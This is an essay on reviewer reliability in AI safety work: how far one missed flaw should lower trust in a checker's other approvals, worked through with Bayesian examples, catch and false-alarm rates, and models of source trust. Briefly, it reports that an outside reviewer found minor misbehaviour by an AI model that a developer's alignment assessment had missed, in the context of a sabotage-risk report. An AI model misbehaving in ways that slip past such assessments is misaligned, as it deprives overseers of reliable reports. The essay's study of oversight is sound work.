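# When one missed flaw should lower trust in a researcher's other safety judgments

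## What a missed flaw can and cannot show

Much AI safety work is checking. A researcher reads a proof, a piece of code or an argument that a system is safe to release, and either approves it or sends it back. Other people then act on the approval without repeating the work. Sometimes a later reader finds a missed flaw, which is a real defect that the researcher failed to notice while checking. The people who relied on that researcher then have to decide how much to trust the researcher's other approvals.

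Suppose a reviewer at an AI company approves an argument that a new model is too weak to automate research and development. The argument rests partly on a survey of staff who use the model. A colleague rereads the survey and notices that the tally counts one blank answer as a "no". The reviewer approved a dozen other safety arguments that year, and nobody has time to review them all again.

The blank answer in this fictional reviewer's case comes from a real one. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research and development. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and externally reviews such reports, found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a negative one. More seriously, METR faulted the survey's sample size and coarse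 answer options, and it thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR judged the report's evidence inadequate but still accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, which consisted of its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

Arguments like this can be published with the names of the people who vouched for them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) lists four authors and two internal reviewers, and it was published alongside an outside review by METR. If someone found a flaw in such a report, readers would know who had missed it and would quickly move from questioning the argument to questioning those people.

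### Two ways an error spreads

One way a flaw can affect other work is through logical dependency, where one result uses another and loses its support if the other fails, regardless of who wrote either. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal AI model and withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. Any other work that relied on that construction would also have lost its support, however careful the researcher, while manuscripts that didn't use it were unaffected by its failure.

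A single argument can also depend on each of its parts. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) works through a fragment of one with seven components. To be 95% confident in the overall claim, an assessor needed 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. If a reader then finds a flaw that cuts confidence in one component to 50%, confidence in the overall claim drops to about 48%, even with the other six unchanged, although a claim that has lost its support may still be true. This calculation assumes that the claim needs every component and that the components are independent. When several separate lines of evidence support the same claim, losing one lowers confidence much less. That is roughly what happened with Opus 4.6, where METR gave the survey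 little weight and other evidence supported the conclusion.

If a piece of work does not use the flawed step, the flaw can count against it only through what it suggests about the researcher. OpenAI's other 719 manuscripts came from the same source as the three bad ones, and if one sign error got past whatever checks OpenAI ran, similar errors may remain elsewhere. METR (2026) reasoned this way in an earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developers' work. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour by the model that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught, and this contributed to its impression that other, similar behaviour might have gone undetected. METR was inferring how sensitive the assessment was, since the known cases did not themselves imply that there were others. It still agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was very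 low, though it said it would have been less sure if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

If a result depends on a flawed step, someone has to trace the dependency and then repair or drop the result, whatever the author's reputation. If the result and the flawed work share only an author, it makes sense to spot-check the result or give it somewhat less weight. Neither is necessary for a proof that readers can verify directly.

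People often know that two pieces of work are connected but not whether one relies on the other. *Errors in Science* describes a 2023 research synthesis that credited school gardening with improving children's body mass index. The papers it cited for this had either not measured body mass index, found no change in it, or not studied gardening as the main intervention. A 2025 review then cited the synthesis as evidence of improvement. The review's claim relied on the synthesis, but many citations reflect a weaker connection.

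Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, tested whether citing retracted work predicts a paper's own retraction. He identified which of 10.5 million biomedical papers from 2015 to 2023 cited work that journals had retracted by the end of January 2024, then checked which papers journals retracted over the next 33 months. The later retraction rate was 0.035% for papers with no retracted reference and 0.27% for papers with one. Among papers from the same journal and year, those citing retracted work still had about three times the odds of later retraction. But journals later retracted only nine of the 1,000 papers with the most retracted references. Many papers at the top of that ranking are review articles, which journals almost never retract, presumably because a review can discuss a bad paper without building on it. Papers that cited no retracted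 work accounted for 84% of the later retractions.

Mohasel Arjomandi calls such a link "a reason to look, not evidence of a problem". Strictly, tripled odds are evidence, but weak evidence when journals retract fewer than one paper in 2,000 to begin with. The study concerns papers, not people, so it is only an analogy for judging a reviewer, but there too a real association will fall short of a useful verdict.

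### Measuring a reviewer

If an examiner plants 20 flaws in a stack of safety arguments and a reviewer finds 15, her catch rate, the share of flaws she finds, is 75%. If she also objects to 5 of 100 sound steps, her false alarm rate, the share of sound steps she objects to, is 5%. Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer who objects to everything catches every flaw. Calibration is how closely her stated confidence matches how often she is right. If she is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the arguments she calls 90% likely to hold up will hold up.

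A person's track record is all of their checkable judgments, right and wrong, not only the memorable ones. In *‘Everyone gets it wrong sometimes’ is a bad argument*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski compares a scientist who publishes 100 papers, 5 of which make claims that prove wrong, with one who also gets 5 papers wrong but has published only those 5. To discount a judgment is to give it less weight than before without ignoring it. A discounted approval might need a second reader where one used to be enough.

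A single missed flaw shows very little on these measures. It proves that the reviewer's catch rate is below 100%, which was already a safe assumption. We cannot calculate the rate from one miss, because outside a test with planted flaws, nobody knows how many flaws there were to find. The miss also does not show how often she raises false alarms, and it is evidence about her calibration only if she said how sure she was.

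Whose work contained the flaw also matters. Authors tend to see what they meant to write instead of what is on the page, so they very commonly miss flaws in their own work. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends appointing challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws, because they can counter biases inside the team that built the system. A challenger who misses a flaw has failed at her one task, though she may have had a few days with material that the author had for months. Authors with strict habits still miss flaws. Baker (2025), whose research group publishes its data and code, holds that researchers should treat a surprising result as a bug until they have eliminated every other possibility. His public list of the group's corrected errors still includes an input-data error that readers found.

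A wrong forecast may involve no flaw at all. If someone gives each of many events an 80% chance, about one in five should fail to happen. Kucharski's example is the claim, in early 2021, that COVID vaccines were substantially reducing transmission. It was correct for the variants then in circulation. After Omicron appeared late that year, vaccines could no longer prevent waves of infection, but predicting this would have required strong assumptions about how the virus would evolve. A reviewer who approves a broken proof doesn't have this excuse, because the defect was already in the proof when she read it.

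### Amnesia, or a fuss about nothing

People have opposing intuitions about whether an error on one subject should lower trust in a source's other work. The novelist Michael Crichton argued for distrust in 2002, when he named the failure to apply it "Gell-Mann amnesia". In the passage quoted in Cook's *Gell-Mann amnesia and its opposite*, a reader opens the newspaper at a subject he knows well (physics for Murray Gell-Mann, show business for Crichton) and finds that the journalist has cause and effect backwards. He then turns the page and reads the foreign news as if it were more reliable. Crichton had once discussed the effect with Gell-Mann, and admitted that he used the famous name to lend the idea importance. He contrasted the effect with the courtroom maxim "false in one thing, false in everything". His reasoning is good, because the page a reader can check is a sample of the pages he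 can't, and the reader ignores that evidence.

The same logic can raise trust. Cook, who knows statistics, tried a podcast on other subjects. It was mostly correct on the statistical matters he had looked into, so he came to expect more accuracy from the rest.

Crichton, however, complained of several errors in one story and a newspaper full of such stories, which is far more than one missed flaw. His premise is also open to dispute. *Is the Gell-Mann effect overrated?* is a post by a mathematician who now works in biomedical research. He finds that good newspapers cover both fields accurately, and he suspects that experts pounce on small slips. One scientist had complained about headlines that credited Neanderthal genes for early rising, but his own talk was titled "Are neanderthals keeping me up at night?", which got the direction of the effect wrong. The studies cited in the post are mixed.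 One from 2004 found that most newspaper articles were faithful to the underlying scientific papers but overemphasized benefits. One from 2012 found spin in coverage of 21 out of 41 clinical trials, mostly the same spin as in the press release and the paper's own abstract. So some of the errors that readers blame on journalists began with the scientists, and anyone judging a reviewer faces the same problem of working out who made the error.

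The opposite intuition is that a single error counts for little because everyone errs. *Being Wrong Doesn't Mean You're Stupid and Bad, Probably* illustrates this, half in jest, by supposing that 5% of people are both stupid and bad, and that they are wrong about a given thing 90% of the time, compared with 80% for people who are neither and 85% for people who are only one. Learning that somebody was wrong then raises the probability that they are both from 5% to 5.42%. The arithmetic is right, but the increase is small almost entirely because the example assumes that good and bad thinkers err at nearly the same rate. A commenter also objected that knowing how a person reached the mistaken view, and how confidently they held it, can be much stronger evidence than the mistake alone.

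Others defend tolerating errors for its effects. In *Epistemic Tenure*, Garrabrant argues that people should keep paying attention to a thinker they respect even after the thinker says something obviously wrong. His reason is that someone who expects to lose standing over a bad idea may stop having unusual ideas, including good ones, rather than that the thinker may turn out to be right. Garrabrant is unsure how far he believes this, and according to one reply, the error should usually count against the thinker but be weighed with the whole record. Alexander (2019), in *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out*, goes further and sets aside whether readers respect the thinker. He treats a public intellectual as a black box that produces arguments for readers to evaluate, and thinks a box that is wrong half the time can still be useful if its errors are obvious.

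That works much better for ideas than for approvals. Another commenter on Garrabrant's post distinguishes people who are good sources of hypotheses from people who are good sources of conclusions. A reader can test a hypothesis before using it. A safety sign-off is a conclusion, and it is useful only if other people can rely on it without repeating the evaluation.

### What decides between them

Kucharski argues that "everyone gets it wrong sometimes" lumps together errors of very different seriousness, and he first considers how easy an error was to avoid. During the pandemic, some people claimed that COVID killed only 0.01% of those it infected in countries like the UK. A single division would have shown that this was wrong, because more than 50,000 people died of COVID in the UK in 2020, which at that rate would imply over 500 million infections, several times the country's population.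 A reviewer who misses an error that easy to catch probably didn't check, whereas a subtle flaw can get past someone who checked carefully.

How easy a flaw was to catch affects how much missing it reveals about a reviewer. A single miss can be strong evidence against the reviewer if nearly all competent reviewers would have caught the flaw, but it doesn't help distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones when nearly everyone competent would have missed it.

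How an error came to light also matters, because some reported errors are not errors and real ones are not equally visible. In *Gell-Mann Earworms*, Holden Karnofsky tries to keep up the constant distrust that Crichton wanted, and he applies it to accusations as well. When he reads a takedown of someone's essay, he assumes the critic has probably misread it until he has checked the original. Baker's errors are visible because he releases his data and code and lists his corrections. A group that did neither could seem more reliable while being less so. Yet readers may trust a researcher less for disclosing errors. Nieman Lab's *The corrections dilemma* (2023) describes research in which corrections left news audiences better informed but less trusting.

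The kind of error also matters. Medical trials conventionally accept a 5% risk of finding an effect that isn't there and a 20% risk of missing a real one. Kucharski suggests borrowing that ratio, so that claiming to know too much counts against a person more than claiming to know too little. By that standard, a reviewer who approves a broken safety argument has claimed to know too much, which is a worse error than withholding approval from a sound one.

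The remaining factor is transfer, or how well reliability on one kind of question predicts reliability on another. Cook trusted a podcast more on other subjects because it was accurate about statistics, and Crichton thought that a botched story about show business should lower a reader's trust in the foreign news. Both inferences require fairly strong transfer. If transfer is weak, a missed flaw in a proof should lower trust in the reviewer's judgment of other proofs but barely change trust in her opinion of a staff survey.

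## How far a single miss should move an estimate of reliability

If the reviewer's next job is the same kind of work as the one where she missed the flaw, how much trust she should lose depends mainly on how much more often careless reviewers miss such a flaw than careful ones do.

A hypothetical pool of reviewers can show how one miss should affect the decisions that depend on it. In this pool, 80% of reviewers are careful and catch 60% of ordinary flaws, while the other 20% are careless and catch 20% of them. Someone who knows nothing else about a reviewer from this pool should expect her to catch 52% of ordinary flaws.

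If 100 of these reviewers each face one ordinary flaw, 32 of the 80 careful reviewers and 16 of the 20 careless ones miss it. That makes 48 misses, 32 of them by careful reviewers. A single miss therefore lowers the chance that a reviewer is careful from 80% to 67%, and her expected catch rate from 52% to 47%.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the same answer more quickly in terms of odds:

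odds of careful after the miss = odds of careful before the miss ÷ likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the miss is from a careless reviewer than from a careful one. Here it is 80% ÷ 40% = 2, so the odds that she is careful fall from 4:1 to 2:1. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, use the same kind of ratio to measure how informative a pregnancy test is, dividing its true-positive rate by its false-positive rate. A pregnancy test with a ratio of 2 would be very poor.

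A careful reviewer is three times as likely as a careless one to catch an ordinary flaw, so one catch multiplies the odds that a reviewer is careful by 3. A reviewer who misses one ordinary flaw and catches the next ends up with odds of 6 to 1, or 86%, which is higher than where she started. This is reasonable because nearly half of all reviewers in this pool would have missed the first flaw.

### Easy flaws and hard ones

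How far a miss should lower the estimate depends heavily on how hard the flaw is to catch. Suppose a reviewer has an 80% chance of being careful, and that careful reviewers catch 98% of easy flaws while careless ones catch 70%. Careless reviewers are then 15 times as likely to miss an easy flaw (30% against 2%), so one miss lowers the chance that she is careful to 21%. Her expected catch rate on ordinary flaws drops to 28%. If careful reviewers catch 10% of a certain kind of hard flaw and careless ones catch 2%, careless reviewers are only 1.09 times as likely to miss one (98% against 90%), and a miss lowers the chance that she is careful only from 80% to 79%.

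The pattern reverses for catches. Catching the hard flaw raises the chance that the researcher is careful to 95%, while catching the easy one raises it only to 85%. A record of easy catches and hard misses is therefore weak evidence of whether someone is careful.

The estimate also depends on what people knew about her beforehand. If a long record had already made them 99% sure that she was careful, they would still be 87% sure after she missed the easy flaw.

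Often nobody knows how easy the flaw was to spot. If it was equally likely to be ordinary or easy, a careful reviewer had a 21% chance of missing it and a careless one had a 55% chance. The ratio is 2.6, so the chance that she is careful falls to 60%. This is close to the result for an ordinary flaw because missed flaws are more likely to be ordinary than easy. Averaging the ratios for ordinary and easy flaws, 2 and 15, would overstate the evidence.

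Item response theory, which test designers use to separate a person's ability from a question's difficulty, has a general formula for this. Applied to reviewing, it is:

P(catch) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the reviewer's skill, b is the difficulty of the flaw, and a is how sharply the flaw separates skilled reviewers from unskilled ones. A reviewer whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of catching the flaw. If a careful reviewer has skill θ₁ and a careless one has skill θ₂, the likelihood ratio of a miss is:

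(1 + e^(a(θ₁ − b))) / (1 + e^(a(θ₂ − b)))

This ratio approaches 1 as flaws get harder and rises towards a ceiling of e^(a(θ₁ − θ₂)) as they get easier. For flaws that separate reviewers as sharply as the ordinary ones in the example, the ceiling is 6, so easiness alone cannot produce a ratio of 15. The easy flaw in the example also separates the two groups more sharply, because its value of a is about 1.7 times that of the ordinary flaws.

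Missing a miscounted survey answer should plausibly lower trust in a reviewer, because it suggests that they didn't recount the answers. Almost anyone who recounts them will find the error, and almost nobody else will. Missing a flaw that depends more on luck, such as one that a reader happens to recognise from another project, reveals less about the reviewer's work, even if most people catch it.

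### How much reviewers differ

Real catch rates vary continuously, so dividing researchers into two groups is crude. A Beta distribution describes this variation with two numbers, which act like counts of catches and misses already seen. Beta(6,4) has a mean of 6/10, or 60%. After one more miss it becomes Beta(6,5), with a mean of 6/11, or about 55%.

Beta(0.6,0.4) also has a mean of 60%, but its two parameters add up to only one observation. One miss turns it into Beta(0.6,1.4), and the mean drops to 0.6/2, or 30%. The same miss therefore lowers the reviewer's expected catch rate by 30 points under this distribution, compared with 5 under the other.

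The reason is the spread among people. Under Beta(6,4), most reviewers catch between 45% and 75% of flaws, so even a bad reviewer is not much worse than a good one. Under Beta(0.6,0.4), many reviewers catch nearly everything or nearly nothing, and a miss is a strong hint that this reviewer belongs to the second group. A simple rule covers both cases:

fall in expected catch rate = variance of catch rates ÷ average miss rate

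The rule comes from weighting each possible catch rate p by 1 − p, the chance that someone with that rate would miss the flaw. It gives a fall of about 5 points (0.0218 ÷ 0.4) for Beta(6,4) and 30 points (0.12 ÷ 0.4) for Beta(0.6,0.4). It also reproduces the 5-point fall in the pool of careful and careless reviewers. If all reviewers had exactly the same catch rate, the variance would be zero and a miss would not change the estimate for any of them, even if that rate were very low.

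People who disagree about how much one miss should count may disagree about how much reviewers differ in how often they catch flaws. Measuring their catch rates can settle that better than intuition can.

A track record makes the starting assumption matter much less. Suppose a reviewer has already caught 30 of 50 flaws planted to test her. Starting from either distribution, her expected catch rate is 60% after the test and 59% after one further miss.

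### Errors that someone went looking for

These calculations assume that someone picked the judgment before knowing how it would turn out. But many well-known errors came to light because critics went looking for them. This creates a selection effect, because even a very reliable person will have made some errors for critics to find.

If one person is right 90% of the time and another 70%, a judgment picked in advance is three times as likely to be wrong if it came from the less reliable person (30% against 10%). But if critics search 20 judgments and announce that they have found an error, the announcement is almost no evidence of which kind of person made the judgments. The chance of at least one error in 20 is 99.9% for the less reliable person and 88% for the more reliable one, a ratio of only 1.14. If the critics had searched only five judgments, the ratio would have been about 2.

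Knowing how critics searched can even make the discovery of an error count in the person's favour. If they checked all 20 judgments and found exactly one error, that result is about 40 times as probable for someone who is right 90% of the time as for someone who is right 70% of the time, because the 19 correct judgments outweigh the one error.

Something similar happens if a critic checks the judgments in order and stops at the first error. An error in the first judgment favours the less reliable person by a likelihood ratio of 3, but if the first error is in the fifth, the ratio is only 1.1. A first error in the sixth judgment or later favours the more reliable person, slightly at the sixth and by about 3 to 1 at the tenth. These figures assume that errors are independent and that critics recognise every one. If critics miss some errors, a clean result is less reassuring.

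Selective examples can also distort judgments about a whole field. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow objected to a case of this in *NP is Hard* (2018), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Most researchers in his field believe that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Some doubters had argued that this belief might be wrong because past results had surprised the field. Fortnow replied that they were cherry-picking and ignoring the vast majority of theorems, which had turned out as expected. He compared their argument to expecting a lottery ticket to win because other tickets have won.

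He is right that a list of surprises cannot show how often experts are wrong without a count of the times they were right. But his objection is weaker against a test set in advance. If researchers write down their ten most confident beliefs and three fail, nobody can dismiss those three as cherry-picked.

### What the miss does to her other verdicts

If 30% of the safety arguments read by the pool of careful and careless reviewers contain an ordinary flaw, then 300 of every 1,000 arguments are flawed and 700 are sound. A reviewer with an expected catch rate of 52% will pass 144 of the flawed ones. If every reviewer has a false alarm rate of 5%, she will also pass 665 of the sound ones. An argument she passes therefore has a 144 in 809 chance of containing a flaw, or about 18%.

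A miss changes these figures as follows.

| What she missed | Chance she is careful | Expected catch rate | Risk of a flaw after "no flaw found" | Chance of a real flaw after "flaw found" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 52% | 18% | 82% |
| A hard flaw | 79% | 51% | 18% | 82% |
| An ordinary flaw | 67% | 47% | 19% | 80% |
| An easy flaw | 21% | 28% | 24% | 71% |

An ordinary miss barely affects her other approvals, partly because they were never very strong, since an 18% risk remained before anyone knew of a miss. People who are shocked that she missed an ordinary flaw were probably already relying on her too heavily.

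Missing an easily spotted flaw should lower trust in a researcher more than missing an ordinary one. Before the miss, her approval lowered the estimated risk of a flaw from 30% to 18%. After she misses an easy flaw, her approval leaves the estimate above 24%. A manager willing to accept a 20% risk could still act on her approval after an ordinary miss, but not after an easy one.

If a second reviewer from the pool also reads the argument and finds nothing, the risk falls from 24% to 14%, which is lower than the pre-miss estimate based on the first reviewer's approval alone. This assumes that the two reviewers miss flaws independently, which is least plausible for flaws that are hard for everyone to find.

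A missed flaw should lower trust in her warnings less than in her approvals. Even after she misses an easy flaw, 71% of the flaws she reports are real. She also has to say where a reported flaw is, so a colleague can check it directly. If she writes that the survey tally counts a blank answer as a "no", anyone can open the survey and look, and her reputation soon stops mattering. An approval doesn't identify anything specific to inspect, so checking it properly means repeating the review. Ignoring the flaws she reports because she missed one would therefore be a mistake.

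The table assumes that careless reviewers raise no more false alarms than careful ones. If they raised false alarms on 15% of sound arguments instead of 5%, missing an easy flaw would lower the chance that a reviewer's reported flaw is real from 76% to 49%. But some reviewers miss flaws because they are reluctant to object. If the careless reviewers raised false alarms on only 1% of sound arguments, the same miss would slightly raise that chance, from 84% to 87%. The number of false alarms in a reviewer's record can show whether she reads sloppily or objects only when she is certain, which a single miss cannot.

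### Errors that nearly everyone made

If nearly every competent person made the same mistake, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. An example occurred in theoretical computer science in October 2026.

One of the field's standard problems, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. Another, all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had produced only slight speedups that left both exponents unchanged. Researchers hypothesized that no method could lower either exponent, and used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard too.

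*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproved both hypotheses by lowering the exponent to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. It solves a version of a problem about triangles in networks, to which researchers had already reduced both 3SUM and APSP. Many researchers had considered the triangle problem one of the most reliably hard in the field, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that "the evidence seemed good". They add in a footnote that they had earlier tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed.

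Suppose 95% of careful researchers and 98% of careless ones had accepted the hypotheses. The likelihood ratio would be 1.03, and learning that a researcher had accepted them would lower the chance that she was careful from 80% to 79.5%. Her mistake was also closer to a bad forecast than to a missed flaw, because a hypothesis has no proof to check.

In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Gasarch described his own mistaken beliefs. In notes from two years earlier, he had called the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses "widely believed" and agreed with them. He had also accepted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which holds that 3-SAT, a basic problem about satisfying logical formulas, takes exponential time in the number of variables. He relied mostly on the fact that many people had tried and failed to find faster methods, which he acknowledged was not mathematical evidence.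 All three beliefs failed within weeks. He scored himself "1-for-4", counting the Unique Games Conjecture, another of his favourite hardness assumptions, which turned out to be true.

That score looks worse than it is. One algorithm refuted both the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, so those two errors are nearly one. Gasarch also posted the notes after they had become outdated, and people whose old notes held up had less reason to post them.

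Errors that share a cause can also inflate a success rate. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, had long doubted SETH, a stronger version of ETH. SETH is the hypothesis that no algorithm for general satisfiability problems can do much better than trying every possible assignment. Williams confirmed in an interview with Peterman, *MIT Complexity Theorist*, that he was on record as not believing it, which Peterman described as a minority opinion. Seto's *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* reproduces Williams's published estimates, which gave SETH a 25% chance of being true and ETH a 70% chance.

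Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that an OpenAI proof then refuted ETH, and with it SETH, because SETH implies ETH. An imaginary colleague might have given SETH an 80% chance of being true and ETH a 90% chance. Williams gave the failure of SETH 3.75 times as much probability as this colleague did, and the failure of ETH three times as much. Multiplying these ratios would be wrong, because the failure of ETH guarantees the failure of SETH. The total evidence in Williams's favour is a ratio of 3, even though he thought ETH was more likely true than false.

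He told Peterman that the truth of SETH was almost irrelevant to him, because believing it false gave him good ideas. His failed attempts to refute it had led him to solve other problems. That is a good reason to work on a hypothesis, but it makes his success even weaker evidence that he is good at judging which hypotheses are true.

A shared error can still lower trust in everyone who made it. The example of careful and careless reviewers assumes that their catch rates are known, so a miss can only change the estimate of which group a reviewer belongs to. But the rates are uncertain, and a flaw that nearly everyone misses is evidence that all the rates are lower than people thought. After October 2026, "many experts have tried and failed" became weaker evidence that a problem is hard, no matter who says it. Gasarch suggested replacing the 3SUM hypothesis with one that puts the limit at n^1.5,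 and joked that this would last until AI reached an exponent of 1.499999.

The researchers' proofs remained valid. They had shown that a faster method for one problem would give a faster method for another, which is how a single algorithm led to faster methods for many problems. Results that depended on the refuted hypotheses lost their support but were not shown to be false. For example, it is now an open question whether a computer can find three points on a line, among n points in a plane, in substantially fewer than n² steps. Fortnow makes the same point about results that relied on ETH and SETH.

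### Errors in dispute

Nobody would defend counting a blank survey answer as a "no", but a reviewer might well defend a survey's sample size after a colleague objected to it. In that dispute, a third person deciding how far to trust the reviewer may have nothing to go on except an opinion about who is right.

von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, distinguish two ways of estimating a source's reliability. An outcome-based estimate compares what the source said with what turned out to be true. A belief-based estimate compares it with what the listener already thinks. If someone says that the Earth is flat, a listener who uses the belief-based method becomes very slightly more inclined to believe it and trusts the speaker less.

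*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which participants read claims from sources such as a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Some claims were expected and others were surprising, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. Participants revised their view of a source according to how expected its claim was, and gave more weight to claims from sources that seemed more reliable.

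Collins and colleagues describe two mathematical models of this process. In the model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one reports as if flipping a coin. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the reviewer is reliable and a 20% chance that the survey's sample was large enough. If the reviewer then says the sample was large enough, the reader's confidence in her reliability drops from 80% to 62%, and their confidence in the sample rises from 20% to 69%. A reader who trusts the reviewer this much should revise their view of the survey more than their view of her.

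Support from someone else can restore the lost trust. If a second reviewer of the same standing independently agrees that the sample was large enough, the reader's confidence in the first reviewer rises to 85%, above where it began. This requires independence, which *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* defines to mean that no source's report depends on what the other sources report. Two reviewers who worked from the same summary would not qualify. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested the Bovens–Hartmann model with both independent sources and sources that shared a background, and their results supported the model.

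The model fits reviewers poorly once someone settles the dispute, because it assumes that reliable sources never err. A single proven error therefore marks a source as unreliable, and every reviewer who catches fewer than 100% of flaws would eventually be rated no better than a coin flip.

The model by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere avoids this by treating reliability as a range of possible values. Let P be the reader's confidence in a claim before the source asserts it, and let r be the source's expected reliability, meaning the chance that its claims are right. After the source asserts the claim, the reader's confidence in it becomes:

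rP / (rP + (1 − r)(1 − P))

The reader then multiplies the weight on each possible reliability x by xP + (1 − x)(1 − P), and rescales the weights so they add up to 1. If the reader is certain that the claim is false, P is zero and the reader multiplies each weight by 1 − x, as in the Beta calculation for a proven miss. If the reader has no view either way, P is 50% and the estimate of the source's reliability does not change.

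Suppose a reader starts with a Beta(6,4) prior for the reviewer's reliability and is 80% sure that her claim about the sample is wrong. When she makes the claim, the reader's estimate of her reliability falls from 60% to 57%, compared with 55% for a proven error. A second reader with the same prior who is 80% sure that she is right would raise the estimate to 62%. Both readers change their estimates without learning anything about whether she was correct.

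Repeated disputes make this much worse. If the first reader disagrees with her as strongly about ten separate questions, that reader's estimate of her reliability falls to 37%. If the second reader agrees with her as strongly about all ten, the second reader's estimate rises to 76%. Both estimates change even though nobody has settled any of the ten questions. The first reader now thinks she is wrong more often than right, and so should treat her support for a claim as evidence against it.

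Simulations of the Olsson model show a similar problem. Von Sydow and colleagues describe earlier simulations in which isolated agents judged sources by agreement. When the sources were fairly reliable, these agents ended up with slightly less accurate beliefs than agents who assumed that every source was right 66% of the time. But they did somewhat better than the others when they started with accurate background knowledge.

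Hahn and colleagues then studied groups of agents that all started undecided about a single claim. They called a group polarised if at least one member ended up almost certain the claim was true and another almost certain it was false. Judging sources by agreement made little difference to accuracy. Among agents that did not communicate, however, it produced polarisation, while agents with fixed trust never polarised. Communication caused even more polarisation, and the two effects reinforced each other. The agents' only motive was accuracy, so such a split among real researchers would not by itself prove bias.

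Henderson and Gebharter show in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that people can polarise merely because they started with different views of how reliable their sources were. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) describes how a person who updates repeatedly can end up trusting only the sources that support their existing evidence.

A reader can avoid most of this by estimating the reviewer's reliability only from settled cases, then using that estimate to weigh the disputed one. Leaving out the single disputed claim changes the estimate by only 3 points. If the sample size matters enough to argue about, someone can repeat the survey with more people and see whether the answer changes.

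## Whether being right on one subject predicts being right on another

Settled cases are the safest basis for judging a reviewer, but they often concern a different subject. Her record may consist mostly of proofs, which other people can check line by line, while the judgment now needed from her is about a staff survey or a forecast that nobody can check for years. Using her proofs to judge her opinion of the survey assumes that some people are more likely than others to be right whatever the subject. This supposed trait is called a general factor of correctness, by analogy with general intelligence, the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others.

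### The argument for a general factor

In *Outside the Laboratory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher who writes about rationality, imagines an apprentice shepherd who has learned to count sheep as they leave the fold and return. When someone gives him a few apples and asks how many there are, he stares blankly because he has only trained on sheep. Anyone watching would suspect that he never understood counting.

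Yudkowsky doubts a scientist's opinions, even in the scientist's own field, if the scientist believes in a spirit world and says that observation can't settle such things. He is especially doubtful on questions that strong evidence and convention have not already settled. People can only learn about something by interacting with it, which is why scientists run experiments, and this holds for spirits as much as for medical devices. A scientist who runs careful experiments at work but drops this rule at home has probably learned it only as a custom of the laboratory.

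If a journal requires random assignment and blinded judges, a scientist who follows these procedures without understanding them can still get a sound result. Following them gives less protection against error when the question is of a new kind and nobody has yet worked out a standard procedure for it. Many safety arguments address such questions.

The argument is weakest where it infers understanding from behaviour. Another of Yudkowsky's examples is an economist with a PhD who buys a lottery ticket every week and so may not really understand expected utility. But the economist may understand it well and enjoy the lottery. People also think less carefully when little depends on the answer, so a silly opinion outside work may only show that someone gave the question little thought. The essay gives no data on how often people who are credulous outside work also do bad work, and Yudkowsky himself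 thinks it too pessimistic to say that scientists are no wiser than anyone else outside their field.

*The Correct Contrarian Cluster*, also by Yudkowsky, proposes a way to test for the trait. He supposes that people who hold one unpopular view tend to hold others, some because they reason well and some because they like unpopular views. To tell them apart, a researcher could list many such views, poll ten thousand educated people, and see which opinions go together. The poll would include a few questions whose answers the researcher is already sure of, to serve as anchors. Critics have since applied this kind of argument to Yudkowsky's own record.

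Yudkowsky's three anchors were atheism, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the rejection of philosophical zombies, which are imaginary beings physically identical to people but without consciousness. If people who agreed with him on all three were much more likely than other contrarians to believe in cold fusion, he would take a closer look at it. He also suggested asking a thousand economists about many-worlds and checking whether those who accept it have different expectations for the economy than those who don't. He had never heard of anyone running such a survey, and said he mostly preferred to analyse the arguments themselves.

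He saw that his anchors have more in common with each other than with a subject like nutrition, so they may test only one style of thinking. Adding more varied questions would help, but it would also make it more likely that one of the anchors is wrong. A commenter asked how anyone who can't follow the mathematics could be certain of many-worlds if many of those who can follow it disagree. The reply was that an anchor only has to be true, however hard it is to see. But whoever designs the survey has to know that it is true. With a wrong anchor, the survey would pick out people who share the designer's mistake. This is the same belief-based way of judging sources, in which a listener trusts whoever already agrees with them.

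### Why the factor is hard to measure

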